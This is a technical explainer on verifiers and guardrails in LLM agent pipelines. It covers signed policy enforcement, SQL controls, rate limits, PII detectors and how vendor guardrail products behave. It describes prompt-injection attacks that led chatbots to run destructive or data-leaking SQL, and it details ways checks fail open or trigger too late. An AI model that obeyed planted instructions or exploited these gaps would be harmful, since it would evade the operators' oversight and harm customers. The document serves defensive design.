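# Custom verifiers in LLM agent pipelines: personal-data, injection and safety checks, their errors and their limits

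## What is a custom verifier, and where does it run in an agent pipeline?

A custom verifier is code that inspects a call an AI agent is about to make, or the result of that call, and can block the call or alter the result. System administrators add one when a list of permissions cannot express the rule they want, for example that no outgoing email may contain another customer's address. Vendors offer similar tools called guardrails, service policies, hooks or middleware. The checks range from an exact comparison of a number with a limit to a second language model's judgment of whether a text looks safe, which is sometimes wrong.

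### The agent loop and an example

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines an agent as a language model with a set of tools and written instructions. Tools are functions or outside services that the surrounding software can call. The software works in a loop, sending the model the conversation so far and receiving either a reply or a request to run a tool with particular arguments. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool request.

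A shop's support assistant might have three tools: `query_db(sql)` runs a query on the shop's database, `send_email(to, body)` sends a message, and `refund(order, amount)` pays money back. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the model first outputs a query for the order, then a refund of 40, a confirmation email, and finally a closing reply. This takes four model calls and three tool calls. Each of these seven calls is an invocation, which is a single call by an agent to a tool, a model or a data source, with its arguments. Every invocation must pass through the policy enforcement point, the component where an organisation applies its rules.

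Outside text can enter this loop through the customer's message and through the database row, which may include a delivery note written by anyone who can place an order. The model processes both as one stream of text, so an instruction that a third party has planted in data such as the delivery note (an indirect prompt injection) can lead to the next tool request. A check run only on the customer's message will not detect it.

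The arguments of a tool call are rarely enough to determine whether the call is acceptable. For example, a refund of 40 on order 5127 is fine if the customer paid at least 40 and nobody has already refunded the order, but the arguments contain neither fact. A check may also receive other information, called the invocation context, such as the user, the session, earlier calls and the time. Products differ considerably in how much of this context they supply. The *Service policy function reference* from Databricks, a data-platform company, lists what a check on a tool call receives: the tool's name and arguments, the identity under which the request runs, whether an agent is acting on a person's behalf, the identifier of that agent's software, and tags that the caller attaches. The tags can't establish identity because the caller can write anything in them. Databricks keeps no state between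 requests, so, as its *Custom guardrail examples* explains, a policy cannot block an agent's other tools for the rest of a session once the agent has read sensitive data.

### Rules that fit a list and rules that need code

Many rules can be written without code, as a declarative policy that lists permitted and forbidden resources and parameter limits for a fixed engine to evaluate. One such rule is "The assistant may call `refund` with an amount of at most 100." *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) defines a language for these policies, MAPL, in which each policy consists of permitted resource patterns, denied patterns and constraints. The constraints can include attestations, which are signed records that an earlier step finished, so the shop could require a "return received" record before any refund. Because every policy has the same three parts, the engine can combine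 two policies mechanically. It permits only what both permit, denies whatever either denies, and applies the tighter of any two limits.

Other rules cannot be handled this way. "At most five refunds per customer per day" needs a counter, and a rule about where a request comes from needs a lookup. "No personal data about anyone except the recipient" requires judging the text, since "Olive Green" in an email body may be a jacket's colour or a customer's name, and no limit on the `body` parameter separates the two. Rajagopalan and Rao list similar jobs for code: detecting personal data, preventing SQL injection (hostile commands hidden in a database query), judging prompt safety with a language model, limiting rates and checking location.

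This division does not match the one between exact and heuristic checks. An exact check decides its stated condition without error, while a heuristic check approximates a condition it cannot decide for certain. The refund counter needs code and is exact. A declarative rule, meanwhile, can be heuristic. One of the sample MAPL policies from Rajagopalan and Rao protects a database by forbidding the words DROP and DELETE in the query. The engine can decide exactly whether a query contains either word, but this only approximates whether the query destroys data. A search for a drop-shoulder sweater contains the first word (assuming the engine ignores case), and SQL has other statements that destroy data. An administrator therefore learns little about how often a rule will be wrong from knowing whether it sits in a policy file or in a function.

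### Counting the errors

Four terms describe how often a heuristic check is wrong. In an invented example, the assistant sends 1,000 emails, 50 of which contain another customer's data, and a scanner checks all 1,000.

| | Contains another customer's data | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Passed | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of sensitive items that the check flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The other 20% is the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are sensitive, here 40 of 59, or about 68%. The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, and a vendor can quote a very good figure for one while the other is poor. Precision also depends on how common sensitive items are,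 so it changes when the same scanner moves to a mailbox where they are rarer.

Most heuristic checks produce a score and flag any item that scores above a threshold. If the shop lowers the threshold, the scanner might flag 47 of the 50 bad emails and also 95 harmless ones. Detection would then rise to 94% and the false-positive rate to 10%, while precision would fall to about 33%. The refund limit of 100 is not a threshold in this sense, because changing it changes the rule itself, and the check still applies that rule without error.

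### Two meanings of "deterministic"

Vendors use the word "deterministic" for two different properties, and anyone who confuses them will expect too much of a pattern match.

In the weaker sense, a check is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. A regular expression, which is a text pattern such as "three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits" for a US Social Security number, has this property. *Guardrails*, from the documentation of LangChain, an open-source framework for building agents, classifies regular expressions and keyword lists as "deterministic guardrails" and warns that they may miss nuanced violations. Such a pattern is only a heuristic for "contains personal data", so it can give the same wrong answer every time.

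Databricks likewise calls its detection of sensitive data deterministic, but the detector can still make mistakes. It matches a category's format, plus a checksum where one applies. For categories that consist only of digits, its blocking mode also requires a checksum or a related word nearby, because the format alone is not enough to identify them. Even the checksum is weak evidence. The Luhn formula for payment cards adds a single check digit, so about one in ten arbitrary numbers satisfies it, and the detector could mistake a fair number of a shop's sixteen-digit order numbers for card numbers.

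In the stronger sense, a deterministic guarantee is a property that holds for every input under stated assumptions. Rajagopalan and Rao use the term this way. They guarantee that every operation the system executes satisfies the written policy, assuming that nobody can forge a signature, that the central services holding keys and policies are trustworthy, and that the enforcement code runs correctly and cannot be bypassed. This guarantees compliance with the policy but does not rule out harm, because a refund of 90 to a fraudster satisfies a limit of 100. Rajagopalan and Rao state clearly that they supply the mechanism while the user supplies the policy. Their reported result of 100% recall and no false positives over 174 test cases also depends on having suitable policies in place. For example, in their re-enactment of an attack on a web-browsing agent, a policy already denied access to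 the paths where credentials were stored.

A language model acting as judge is not reliably deterministic in either sense. Databricks notes that the same input can occasionally get different verdicts.

### The five stages of a verification pipeline

Rajagopalan and Rao combine exact and heuristic checks in one sequence. Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, whose own infrastructure appears in the paper's appendix, so this is a vendor's design as well as a research proposal. Each tool has its own policy enforcement point, which runs on the receiving side, either as a library inside the program or as a separate process next to it. If the model in the shop's assistant outputs `refund(5127, 40)`, for example, the refund tool's enforcement point checks the call.

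1. **Signature.** The assistant's software sends the call with a code, MAC = Sign(K, Args || Policy), where K is a secret or private key and || joins the arguments and the identifier of the governing policy into one string. The enforcement point looks up the assistant's public key and checks the signature. Anyone who changes 40 to 400 on the way invalidates it. The signature also covers a sequence number, so a recorded call does not work a second time.

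2. **Policy binding.** The enforcement point retrieves the policy and confirms that it is the one bound into the signature. This stops an attacker from substituting a laxer policy for the real one.

3. **Policy evaluation.** The enforcement point combines the policies of the organisation with those of the tool. If the company permits refunds up to 200, the support team up to 100 and the refund tool up to 150, the limit is 100. It also checks for any required attestations. A missing policy adds no restriction, so a tool for which nobody has written one relies entirely on the rules for its callers.

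4. **Custom verifiers.** Code that administrators have installed now examines the call. The shop's refund counter belongs here, and so does its scan of email bodies. Verifiers run only on calls that have passed the first three stages, and they can reject a call but cannot revive one that an earlier stage rejected, which is the authors' ground for holding that verifiers leave the core guarantee intact.

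5. **Post-processing.** After the tool has run, further verifiers mask personal data, remove secrets and validate the output. They can keep a home address in a `query_db` result from reaching the model. They cannot take back a refund.

The signature shows which software sent the call, but not why it was sent. If a sentence planted in a delivery note leads the model to output a refund, the assistant's software signs that refund like any other. Rajagopalan and Rao describe a similar case, in which a poisoned document leads a model to request a credentials file. The request has a valid signature, but a policy that denies access to the file's path blocks it. Protection against indirect prompt injection therefore depends on the policy and the verifiers.

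Because the signature covers the arguments, a verifier that rewrote them in the fourth stage would leave a call that nobody had signed. The paper leaves this implicit, but the published pipeline has no such step. Verifiers before the call only accept or reject it, and only post-processing changes anything. In the pipeline diagram, a call is rejected if a custom verifier "fails", which could mean either that the verifier gave a negative verdict or that it crashed.

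### Four production verifiers and who may install them

The paper describes four verifiers that its authors call production verifiers.

- **MemoryIntegrityVerifier** protects what an agent stores between steps. It caps updates at ten a minute, guards the fields that hold the agent's goals and system prompt (its standing instructions), verifies integrity cryptographically and looks for suspicious updates.
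- **WorkflowIntegrityVerifier** enforces the order of steps. It checks prerequisites through a chain of attestations, prevents a completed step from running again and limits a workflow to 3,600 seconds.
- **ToolAuthorizationVerifier** maps roles to tools, permits thirty tool uses a minute, prevents privilege escalation and flags dangerous sequences, such as writing a file and then executing a command.
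- **StorageIntegrityVerifier** stops file paths that climb out of their permitted directory, enforces encryption, classifies data as secret or sensitive, and treats bulk reads as possible theft.

Three of the four verifiers clearly mix exact checks with heuristic ones in a single component. Detecting ten updates a minute only requires counting, whereas deciding what is "suspicious" requires a guess about meaning. Bulk reads also require a guess, because a shop's assistant may read every order of the month either to write a manager's month-end summary or to help someone copy the customer list. Rajagopalan and Rao note that the whole fourth stage "may have FPs" (false positives), but they report no error rate for any of the four verifiers. Their appendix mentions eighteen further verifiers without naming them. These omissions matter because the paper claims to cover nine of the ten risks on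 a well-known list from OWASP, a software security foundation, and part of that coverage comes from verifiers. For example, its coverage of unsafe output handling relies on checks that run after the call, and its coverage of excessive resource use relies on rate limits and quotas.

Only system administrators, not application developers, may check in a verifier. The threat model allows the attacker to control application code, so the attacker could delete any check placed there. Once an administrator declares a verifier, the enforcement point runs it on every matching call. The paper treats the verifier as trusted code and puts attacks that corrupt it out of scope.

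### How current products attach such checks

Commercial and open-source products attach checks at different points in the agent loop. Databricks' *Service policies for AI securables* describes a gateway in front of models and tools. A check there can be a SQL function, a Python function or a prompt for an LLM judge, a language model that classifies a text or an action as acceptable or not. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* is a recipe for a system that runs multi-step jobs and retries failed steps. OpenAI's *Guardrails* documents its Agents SDK, a kit for building agents. LangChain offers middleware, which is code that wraps the steps of the agent loop. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* covers the Claude Agent SDK, where a hook is a function that runs at a fixed event.

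| Product | When the check runs | Can it rewrite arguments? | If the check itself fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks service policies | Before the call and again on the result | No, apart from one built-in redactor | Blocks |
| Temporal recipe | As a separate step; the developer decides what waits for it | No | Retries, then an error without a verdict |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Input guardrails beside the agent by default; tool guardrails before and after the tool | No | Depends on the error settings |
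| LangChain middleware | Before, after or around a step | Yes | An exception stops the run unless a handler catches it |
| Anthropic Claude Agent SDK hooks | Before the call and after it | Yes | On a timeout, blocks before the call and keeps the result after it |

By default, as the second column shows, OpenAI's input guardrails start at the same time as the agent to reduce waiting. The documentation warns that the model may already have run tools by the time a guardrail triggers. In the shop, a guardrail could correctly flag a fraudulent request just after the refund has gone out. Developers can change a setting to make the agent wait for the guardrail to finish. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer. If the shop splits its assistant into a triage agent, a refund agent and a reply agent, neither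 kind covers the refund agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. Tool guardrails do this, but only for function tools that the developer defines. They don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files.

Databricks runs its blocking LLM judges in parallel with one another, and Anthropic does the same with all hooks that match an event. This kind of parallelism is less risky because the call still waits for the verdicts. The exception is a hook that hands its work to the background and returns at once, which can log a call but can no longer block it.

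LangChain gives developers the widest choice of where to run a verifier. Its middleware can run once before the agent starts, once after it finishes, before or after every model call, or around each model or tool call. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* uses the points around the model call to run NVIDIA's checks on every turn of the loop, including intermediate turns where the model requests a tool. By default, LangChain's built-in detector for personal data checks only user messages, not the model's messages or tool results. For the shop, this means it checks the customer's message, where their own address is harmless, but misses other people's addresses returned by `query_db`.

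Databricks gives the clearest guidance on which check suits which rule. It assigns rules about tool names, arguments and the caller's identity to SQL functions, rules that need regular expressions or software libraries to Python functions, and rules that only plain language can state, such as keeping an assistant on topic, to a judge. The SQL functions support only a subset of SQL, which can search for text but cannot verify a format with a checksum. For a judge, the administrator writes the criteria, and Databricks adds a fixed answer format (flagged or not, with an optional confidence score) and an instruction to treat the inspected content as untrusted data. SQL and Python functions return allow, deny or, for tool calls, ask a person.

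Temporal's recipe combines the two approaches in one step. A language model first classifies a text as safe, review or block. Pattern rules then look for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses. Any match raises the verdict to block, whatever the model concluded, and the model's reasoning stays in the record. Because a rule can never lower a verdict, the combined check blocks everything that either part would block. Its detection rate and false-positive rate are therefore each at least as high as either part's alone. If the shop applied the recipe unchanged to its outgoing mail, the check would block every message that mentions the shop's own support email address.

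The products differ most from the signed pipeline in how they handle rewriting. A LangChain wrapper can skip a tool, run it once or run it several times, and can change the request before the tool receives it. A hook in the Claude Agent SDK can return new arguments. Anthropic's example redirects every file the agent writes into an isolated directory and returns "allow", which approves the altered call without asking the user. Such a hook can therefore loosen control as well as tighten it, although a "deny" from any other hook or permission rule still prevails. Returning no decision is safer because, according to Anthropic, the call then goes through the normal permission process. OpenAI's tool guardrails can replace a tool's result with a rejection message but can't edit the arguments. Custom policies in Databricks can neither replace results nor edit arguments, but Databricks says its built-in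 sensitive-data detector redacts both.

The table simplifies most in its last column, which covers whether a check fails closed or open. A check fails closed if a crash or timeout blocks the call, and fails open if the call goes through. Databricks fails closed on everything, including function errors, missing fields, timeouts and an outside vendor that does not answer. In the Claude Agent SDK, the outcome depends on the event. If a hook before a tool call times out, the tool does not run, but if a hook after the call times out, the result is unchanged, so a slow redaction hook lets the unredacted row through. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also accepts checks as shell scripts and web requests, which fail differently. In the May 2026 reference, Anthropic warns that a script must end with exit code 2 to block a call. Exit code 1, the conventional Unix signal for failure, lets the call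 proceed, as does a web-based check whose server is down. A third-party guide, claude.nagdy.me, describes a newer setting that makes a failed hook block the call instead.

When a check cannot run, the system may continue or stop, and the name of a setting does not always make clear which will happen. OpenAI's Guardrails library, which is separate from its Agents SDK, calls its default mode "fail-safe", but in this mode a check that cannot run counts as not triggered and the system continues. A stricter mode raises an error. For tool guardrails in the Agents SDK, the security vendor Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* warns that an exception inside the guardrail either halts the run or disappears into the default error handler, and tells developers to return an explicit rejection. Google Cloud's *Integrate with LangChain* makes the choice visible with a parameter named `fail_open`.

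Programming mistakes in a verifier are harder to catch than crashes, because the pipeline keeps running. The TypeScript example in OpenAI's guardrail documentation is meant to block requests for help with maths homework, but its condition triggers when the request is *not* about homework, so as printed it would allow homework requests and block all others. LangChain's sample safety judge replaces a reply only if the judging model's answer contains the word "UNSAFE", so an empty or garbled answer counts as approval. Databricks' log mode is a partial remedy. It records what a policy would have decided without enforcing it, so an administrator can review the verdicts on real traffic before turning enforcement on.

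Few of these products reserve checks for administrators as strictly as Rajagopalan and Rao do. Databricks comes close, since attaching a built-in policy requires management rights over the service. In Claude Code, any user can define hooks, but administrators can install managed hooks that users cannot turn off, and can block most other hooks. Checks written with OpenAI's kit, LangChain or Temporal's recipe are part of the application's code, so anyone who can edit the application can remove them.

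## What can SQL screening and rate limits decide exactly?

SQL screening and rate limits can determine the form and number of an agent's calls without error. They can establish whether a query only reads data, which rows it can reach, how many refunds went out this minute and their total value, but not whether a call serves a proper purpose. Administrators tend to go wrong by using a word list to approximate something the database could have decided exactly, or by treating an exact count as a measure of misuse.

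### From SQL injection to queries that a model writes

Programs use SQL to query and change relational databases. Classic SQL injection occurs when an application puts a user's input into a query without proper validation, so that the database can treat the input as part of the command (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026, *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*). For example, if a shop's order page inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a query, a visitor who types SQL instead of an order number can change what the query does.

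Parameterised queries remove this weakness. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder, such as `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ?`, and sends the value separately. The database works out the query's structure from the query alone, so it can only compare the value with `id`. If the value contains SQL, the database treats it as an order number and finds no match. The remedy is exact because SQL has a strict grammar. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) contrasts this with prompt injection, where a language model has no clear boundary between code and data and no escaping rule can create one.

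However, the remedy works only if a trusted programmer wrote the fixed part of the query, and the shop's `query_db(sql)` tool has no fixed part. The model writes the whole query after processing customers' messages and delivery notes that anyone could have written. Placeholders could protect individual values, but the model would still choose the tables, columns and conditions. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, lists parameterised queries among the countermeasures, along with read-only execution and output validation. Parameterised queries are a good choice for a shop that can manage with fixed queries, because a tool such as `get_order(id)`, with SQL written by a programmer, restores the full protection. The drawback, according to *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, is that developers must predict all the data that future tasks will need.

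*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of what happens without such protection. The researchers built a job-listing site whose LangChain chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and had full rights over the database. They ran seven attacks, 30 times each, against a chatbot that could make one query per question, one that could make several, or both. Every attack succeeded every time, except for one that worked in 60% of its runs against the chatbot that could make several queries. In the simplest attack, the user just asked the chatbot to run a command, even one that destroys tables, and it did. Attacks also got past prompt instructions that forbade changes to the data and queries about other users. Two further attacks used text planted in a database record, which took effect when somebody else asked an ordinary question.

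The researchers repeated the attacks on six other models, and nearly all the attacks worked on every model that could run the chatbot reliably. GPT-4 resisted best, but only one attack failed on it. Those models are long out of date, so the success rates are only of historical interest. The weakness, however, comes from the design, because an instruction in a prompt is not an access right. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested whether language models could apply a database's roles themselves, using prompting, a verification pipeline and fine-tuning. It still found that some unauthorised requests were allowed and some authorised ones were refused. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, who follow up the 2023 work, conclude that the model usually passes an attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the vulnerability itself.

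### Four controls on the database tool

Suppose customer 812 asks the shop's assistant whether her request to close her account arrived. The model might produce the first of these queries, or the second after processing a planted instruction.

- `SELECT sent_at FROM messages WHERE customer_id = 812 AND body LIKE '%delete my account%'`
- `SELECT name, address FROM customers`

**A forbidden-word list** gets both queries wrong. If the engine ignores case, Rajagopalan and Rao's ban on DROP and DELETE blocks the harmless search and allows the query that returns every customer's address. A longer list does not help much. *AgentNLQ* (2026), a system that turns questions into SQL, stops nine kinds of statement, including UPDATE, CREATE and REPLACE. Used as a plain word list, those nine would catch more destructive queries, but would also block a search for "update my address" and still allow the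 query for every customer's address.

**A syntax tree** avoids the first mistake. A parser breaks the query into its grammatical parts, and "delete my account" appears as a text value inside a SELECT statement. A verifier can then decide exactly whether the query only reads, and which tables and columns it names. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) states the general rule that a role may run a query if it has every permission the query needs. *GROUND* (2026), a system for business analytics, also checks that the query joins tables only in approved ways and contains the user's mandatory row filter. If a check fails, the model receives the list of failures and has up to three revisions to fix the query or abstain. *GRID* (2026) applies the grammar while the model is generating the query, so a model acting for a select-only role cannot produce a delete statement.

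A tree check has two limits. First, the verifier's parser must interpret the query exactly as the database will, and SQL dialects differ, so a verifier should reject anything it cannot parse. Second, finding a condition in a query is much easier than establishing its effect. The filter `customer_id = 812` protects other customers only if nothing else in the query undoes it, which is why *GROUND* also tests whether the filter has been widened. For arbitrary SQL, a tree check can therefore determine exactly what the query contains, but can only judge heuristically which rows it will return.

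**A read-only database role** makes the database itself block writes, so there is no second parser that could interpret a query differently. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a pipeline that switches its PostgreSQL connection to read-only mode as soon as it opens, and rates this as strictly more reliable than prompt-based guardrails alone. A dedicated role without write privileges is more robust still, because it doesn't depend on a program setting up each connection correctly. The administrator should also review which stored functions the role may run, since some run with more privileges than their caller has. These measures don't stop the second query, because it only reads data.

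**Row-level permissions** make a query for other users' data harmless. The database attaches a condition to the table for each user, so a query over `customers` on behalf of customer 812 returns only her own row. Pedro and colleagues achieved the same effect outside the database. Their program replaced each sensitive table in the model's query with a subquery that contained only the current user's rows, which took 1.87 milliseconds on average. PostgreSQL, the database they used, can also do this internally with row-level security, although they describe database permissions as applying to whole tables.

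| Control | What it decides exactly | Search for "delete my account" | Query for all customers' addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden-word list | Whether a listed word occurs | Blocks | Allows |
| Syntax tree | Statement type, tables and columns | Allows | Allows, unless a rule bars the table or demands a filter |
| Read-only role | Whether the role may make this kind of access | Allows | Allows, if the role may read the table |
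| Row-level permissions | Which rows this user can reach | Allows | Returns only the customer's own row |

### Why the exact controls are often missing

Row-level permissions work only if the database can identify the user behind each query, but agents often connect through one shared account. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 254 public servers that link agents to SQL databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. For 207 of them (81.5%), the setup instructions call for more privileges than the code appears to need. Forty-seven explicitly call for root, superuser or all privileges, although the code in 31 of those only reads and inserts rows. These figures cover only the instructions, and administrators may grant less.

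Ma and colleagues gave a reporting server an administrator's credential, and adversarial context then led it to delete a table of users. The database logged the deletion as an authorised operation. To prevent this, they run a program on the database's host that assigns each server process a maximum privilege level (read-only, write or administration) and blocks any query above it. This adds 28 microseconds to the average query and lowers median throughput by 13.6%. They accept that a separate, minimally privileged account for each server "remains a strong baseline". Their three levels also don't restrict which tables a SELECT may read, so the query for all customers' addresses would pass. The shop would be safer with a restricted account and row-level permissions that take the customer's identity from the login, never from an argument that the model writes.

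The official record of CVE-2024-8309 shows how much depends on such an account. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-8309 Detail* describes a flaw in LangChain 0.2.5 that allowed SQL injection through prompt injection. An attacker could potentially steal, alter or delete data, including other tenants' data. MITRE's *SQL Injection in langchain-ai/langchain* (2024), the entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, dates from 29 October 2024. The US standards agency NIST rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, assuming an easy attack over the network with severe effects. The bug-bounty platform huntr.dev, which registered the flaw, rated it 4.9, assuming a difficult local attack with limited effects. Rajagopalan and Rao cite 9.0, which matches neither rating. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* rates the impact as low, partly because the component's documentation already required role-based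 access control.

The label "SQL injection" is also imprecise here. The affected component queries graph databases in a language called Cypher, which is why nodes and relationships appear in the record. A SQL parser would not help against this flaw, but a restricted database account would limit the damage in any query language.

Some attacks work even when the database account is well restricted. Pedro and colleagues repeated their attacks on a bookstore application with about two million reviews, first without their defences and then with them. Restricted roles stopped the four attacks that changed the database, and query rewriting stopped the two that only read other users' data. Neither stopped a planted review that made the chatbot give other users a false answer, because that attack needed no forbidden query. A second language model that inspected the query results caught it and added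 0.35 to 0.51 seconds per question, but the researchers call this a partial mitigation because the second model is also vulnerable to injection.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two more cases. Several legitimate queries can together disclose something that none reveals alone, and a valid query can use so many resources that it denies service to everyone else. A time limit on each query puts an exact bound on the overload, but no comparably simple check exists for the combined disclosure.

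### Three ways to count calls

A rate limit is a verifier that counts calls. Programmers implement a rule such as "at most 30 refunds a minute" in at least three ways, which permit different numbers of calls.

A **fixed window** divides time into blocks, such as clock minutes, and starts a new count in each. It needs only one number in memory. But with a limit of 30 calls per minute, an agent can make 30 calls in the last second of one minute and 30 more in the first second of the next. In general, a limit of n calls per window allows up to 2n calls in a period of the same length.

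A **sliding window** stores the time of each accepted call and allows a new one only if fewer than 30 fall within the preceding 60 seconds. This enforces the rule as most people would understand it, but requires storing up to 30 timestamps for each counter. Some systems save memory by estimating the sliding count from two fixed windows, which makes the check approximate.

A **token bucket** holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens per unit of time until it is full. Each call removes one token, and if the bucket is empty, the call waits or fails. Over any period of length t, the agent can make at most b + rt calls, because it can use up to b tokens already in the bucket and the rt added during the period. With b = 10 and r = 30 a minute, the maximum is 40 calls in one minute and 1,810 in an hour. To allow at most 30 calls in any minute with a bucket of 10, the shop must lower r to 20 a minute.

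### What a limit on refunds guarantees

If the shop caps each refund at 50 dollars and allows 30 refund calls a minute (the rate in Rajagopalan and Rao's ToolAuthorizationVerifier), the assistant can lose at most 30 × 50 = 1,500 dollars a minute. (With a fixed window, 3,000 dollars could go out within two seconds around a boundary.) This bound holds even if an attacker controls every request the model makes, because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

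A rate limit that lets through 1,500 dollars in refunds a minute is a weak bound, since it allows 90,000 dollars an hour and 2.16 million a day. A cumulative cap is usually more useful. Before each refund, the enforcement point adds the new amount to the day's total and rejects the call if the sum exceeds, say, 2,000 dollars. The shop can then lose at most 2,000 dollars a day, and the rate limit only controls how quickly.

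Neither limit checks whether a refund is legitimate. Although the checks are exact, using them to detect fraud produces misses and false positives, as with any other fraud detector. For example, they allow the first fraudulent refund of 50 dollars and block the forty-first refund of the day even if it is honest.

A rate limit's false positives tend to cluster because legitimate requests do. If a batch of lamps is cracked, dozens of customers may deserve refunds within an hour. A token bucket allows a burst of up to b calls, but a product recall will exhaust any limit tight enough to be useful. The shop can then send the excess calls to an employee for approval instead of rejecting them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) judges it impractical to have a user approve every step of a database agent's work, since the approval requests multiply with each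 question and each iteration. Requiring approval only above a limit avoids most of that burden.

### Keys, clocks and simultaneous calls

Every counter is tied to a key, such as a user, an agent or a session, and a poor choice of key can make an exact limit almost useless. With a limit per session, a customer gets a new allowance by opening a new chat. A limit per user prevents this, although someone with twenty accounts still gets twenty allowances. A limit for the whole agent bounds the total loss, but one hostile customer can use it up and leave everyone else without refunds. The shop will probably want at least two counters, one for each customer and one for the whole agent, and to allow a call only if it is within both limits.

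The key must also come from a source that the caller can't alter. If a spending cap used the project tags that callers attach to their own requests in Databricks, one team could use up another team's budget.

The enforcement point should also use its own clock. If the agent's software supplies the time of a call, it can move the call into a window that is still under the limit. Where several servers enforce the limit, their clocks need to agree, or the servers will count calls near a boundary towards different windows.

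Simultaneous calls can exceed a rate limit even when the counter's arithmetic is correct. Suppose the limit is 30 refunds a minute and the count stands at 29. If two requests arrive and both checks read the count before either updates it, both calls pass and the total reaches 31. Checking and increasing the counter in one indivisible operation prevents this, but that is harder when the tool runs in several copies. Rajagopalan and Rao argue that a compromised enforcement point cannot weaken the others, partly because enforcement points share no running state, but a rate limit requires shared state. If three copies of the refund tool each keep a private count, together they can allow 90 refunds a minute, so all the copies must use a count held in a common store.

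### Which limits can software analyse in advance?

A company with dozens of such rules may want software to check them before deployment. The most basic check is whether a rule can ever block anything. For instance, if each customer can have at most five refunds a day of at most 50 dollars each, the daily total cannot exceed 250 dollars. A further cap of 300 dollars per customer per day would never take effect, and probably means that someone mistyped a number.

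Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that software can determine whether a rule ever blocks anything for some counter-based policies but not for others. Theorem 6 shows that it cannot do so in general if the policy language allows two counters that can go up and down without an upper limit, and lets rules test whether a counter is zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so a method that could always tell whether a rule ever blocks anything could also tell whether any given program ever stops, which no method can do.

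Theorem 7 shows that the question is in PSPACE for policies whose counters only rise, whose rules compare counters only with fixed numbers, and in which one customer's counters don't affect another's. This means that a program can always answer the question using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the policy, though the running time may be very long.

The proof relies on two simplifications. If a cap is 5 and the count never falls, the analysis only needs the values 0 to 5 and "more than 5", because every higher count has the same effect. And because customers don't affect one another, the analysis only needs to check whether a single representative customer can exceed the cap. Spending caps for each recipient, fixed quotas and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access all meet these conditions. Fixed windows also meet them, because Ray treats each customer's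 allowance for each day as a new counter that never needs resetting. This requires a trusted clock to supply the day.

Theorem 7 as stated doesn't cover token buckets and sliding windows, because their counts go both up and down. The negative result doesn't rule out analysing them, because it requires counters that can grow without limit, and a bucket never holds more than b tokens.

A rule that the shop's total refunds must never exceed its total sales is harder to analyze, because it compares one counter with another. Ray points out that such comparisons can make analysis impossible in general, even when the counters only rise. The shop could still enforce the rule on every call with one addition and one comparison. Theorem 6 doesn't rule this out, because it limits what software can predict about a set of rules, and an enforcement point only has to apply them to the current call.

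## How well do detectors find personal data in agent traffic?

Detectors reliably find personal data that has a rigid format, but they are much less reliable when recognising it requires understanding the sentence. In tests published in 2026, they caught nearly all email addresses and fewer than half of the place names in untidy text. Individual tools caught between 7% and 77% of highly sensitive details such as a person's religion or health. Scores for a single tool also vary widely, largely because researchers disagree about what to label and what counts as a hit. None of these tests used recorded agent traffic, so a company should test a detector on its own messages and database rows before relying on it.

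### Four methods of detection

The simplest detectors of personally identifiable information (PII) match patterns. Like the one from Databricks, they often flag a bare run of digits only if it passes a checksum or has a context word such as "passport" nearby. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives the example of an order number that passes the checksum for card numbers, so only the words "order number" show that it isn't a card number.

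Names have no fixed format. Named-entity recognition finds them with a model trained on text in which people marked names, places and organisations. The model uses the surrounding words, so it can in principle distinguish a customer named Olive Green from an olive green jacket. spaCy is a widely used library for this.

A token classifier also labels text from its context, but with categories chosen for privacy. OpenAI released one, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. Its model card lists eight categories: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords (OpenAI, 2026). The model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and scores 33 possible labels for each. One label means "not personal". The other 32 combine each category with one of four positions: the token can begin a span of personal data, continue it, end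 it, or be the whole span.

Privacy Filter uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the highest-scoring sequence of labels that forms complete spans. Choosing the best label for each token separately could produce an address that continues without having begun. Six adjustable numbers raise or lower a sequence's score, for example each time a span starts or continues. If the shop from the earlier examples rewards starting and continuing spans, the filter masks more text and misses less personal data, while penalising them reduces false alarms. These settings work much like a threshold, but changing what counts as personal data requires further training.

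The fourth method is to give a language model a list of categories and ask it to return every match. Administrators can add a category by describing it in plain words, without training anything. However, the model may return output that the surrounding software can't use. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) prompted a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with 560 untidy texts. For 14 of them, its output was not valid JSON, the structured format they had requested, and the check found nothing in those texts. Language models are also poor at reporting where in a text a match occurs, so in *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) searched the original text for each string that a model returned.

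### Presidio as a combined system

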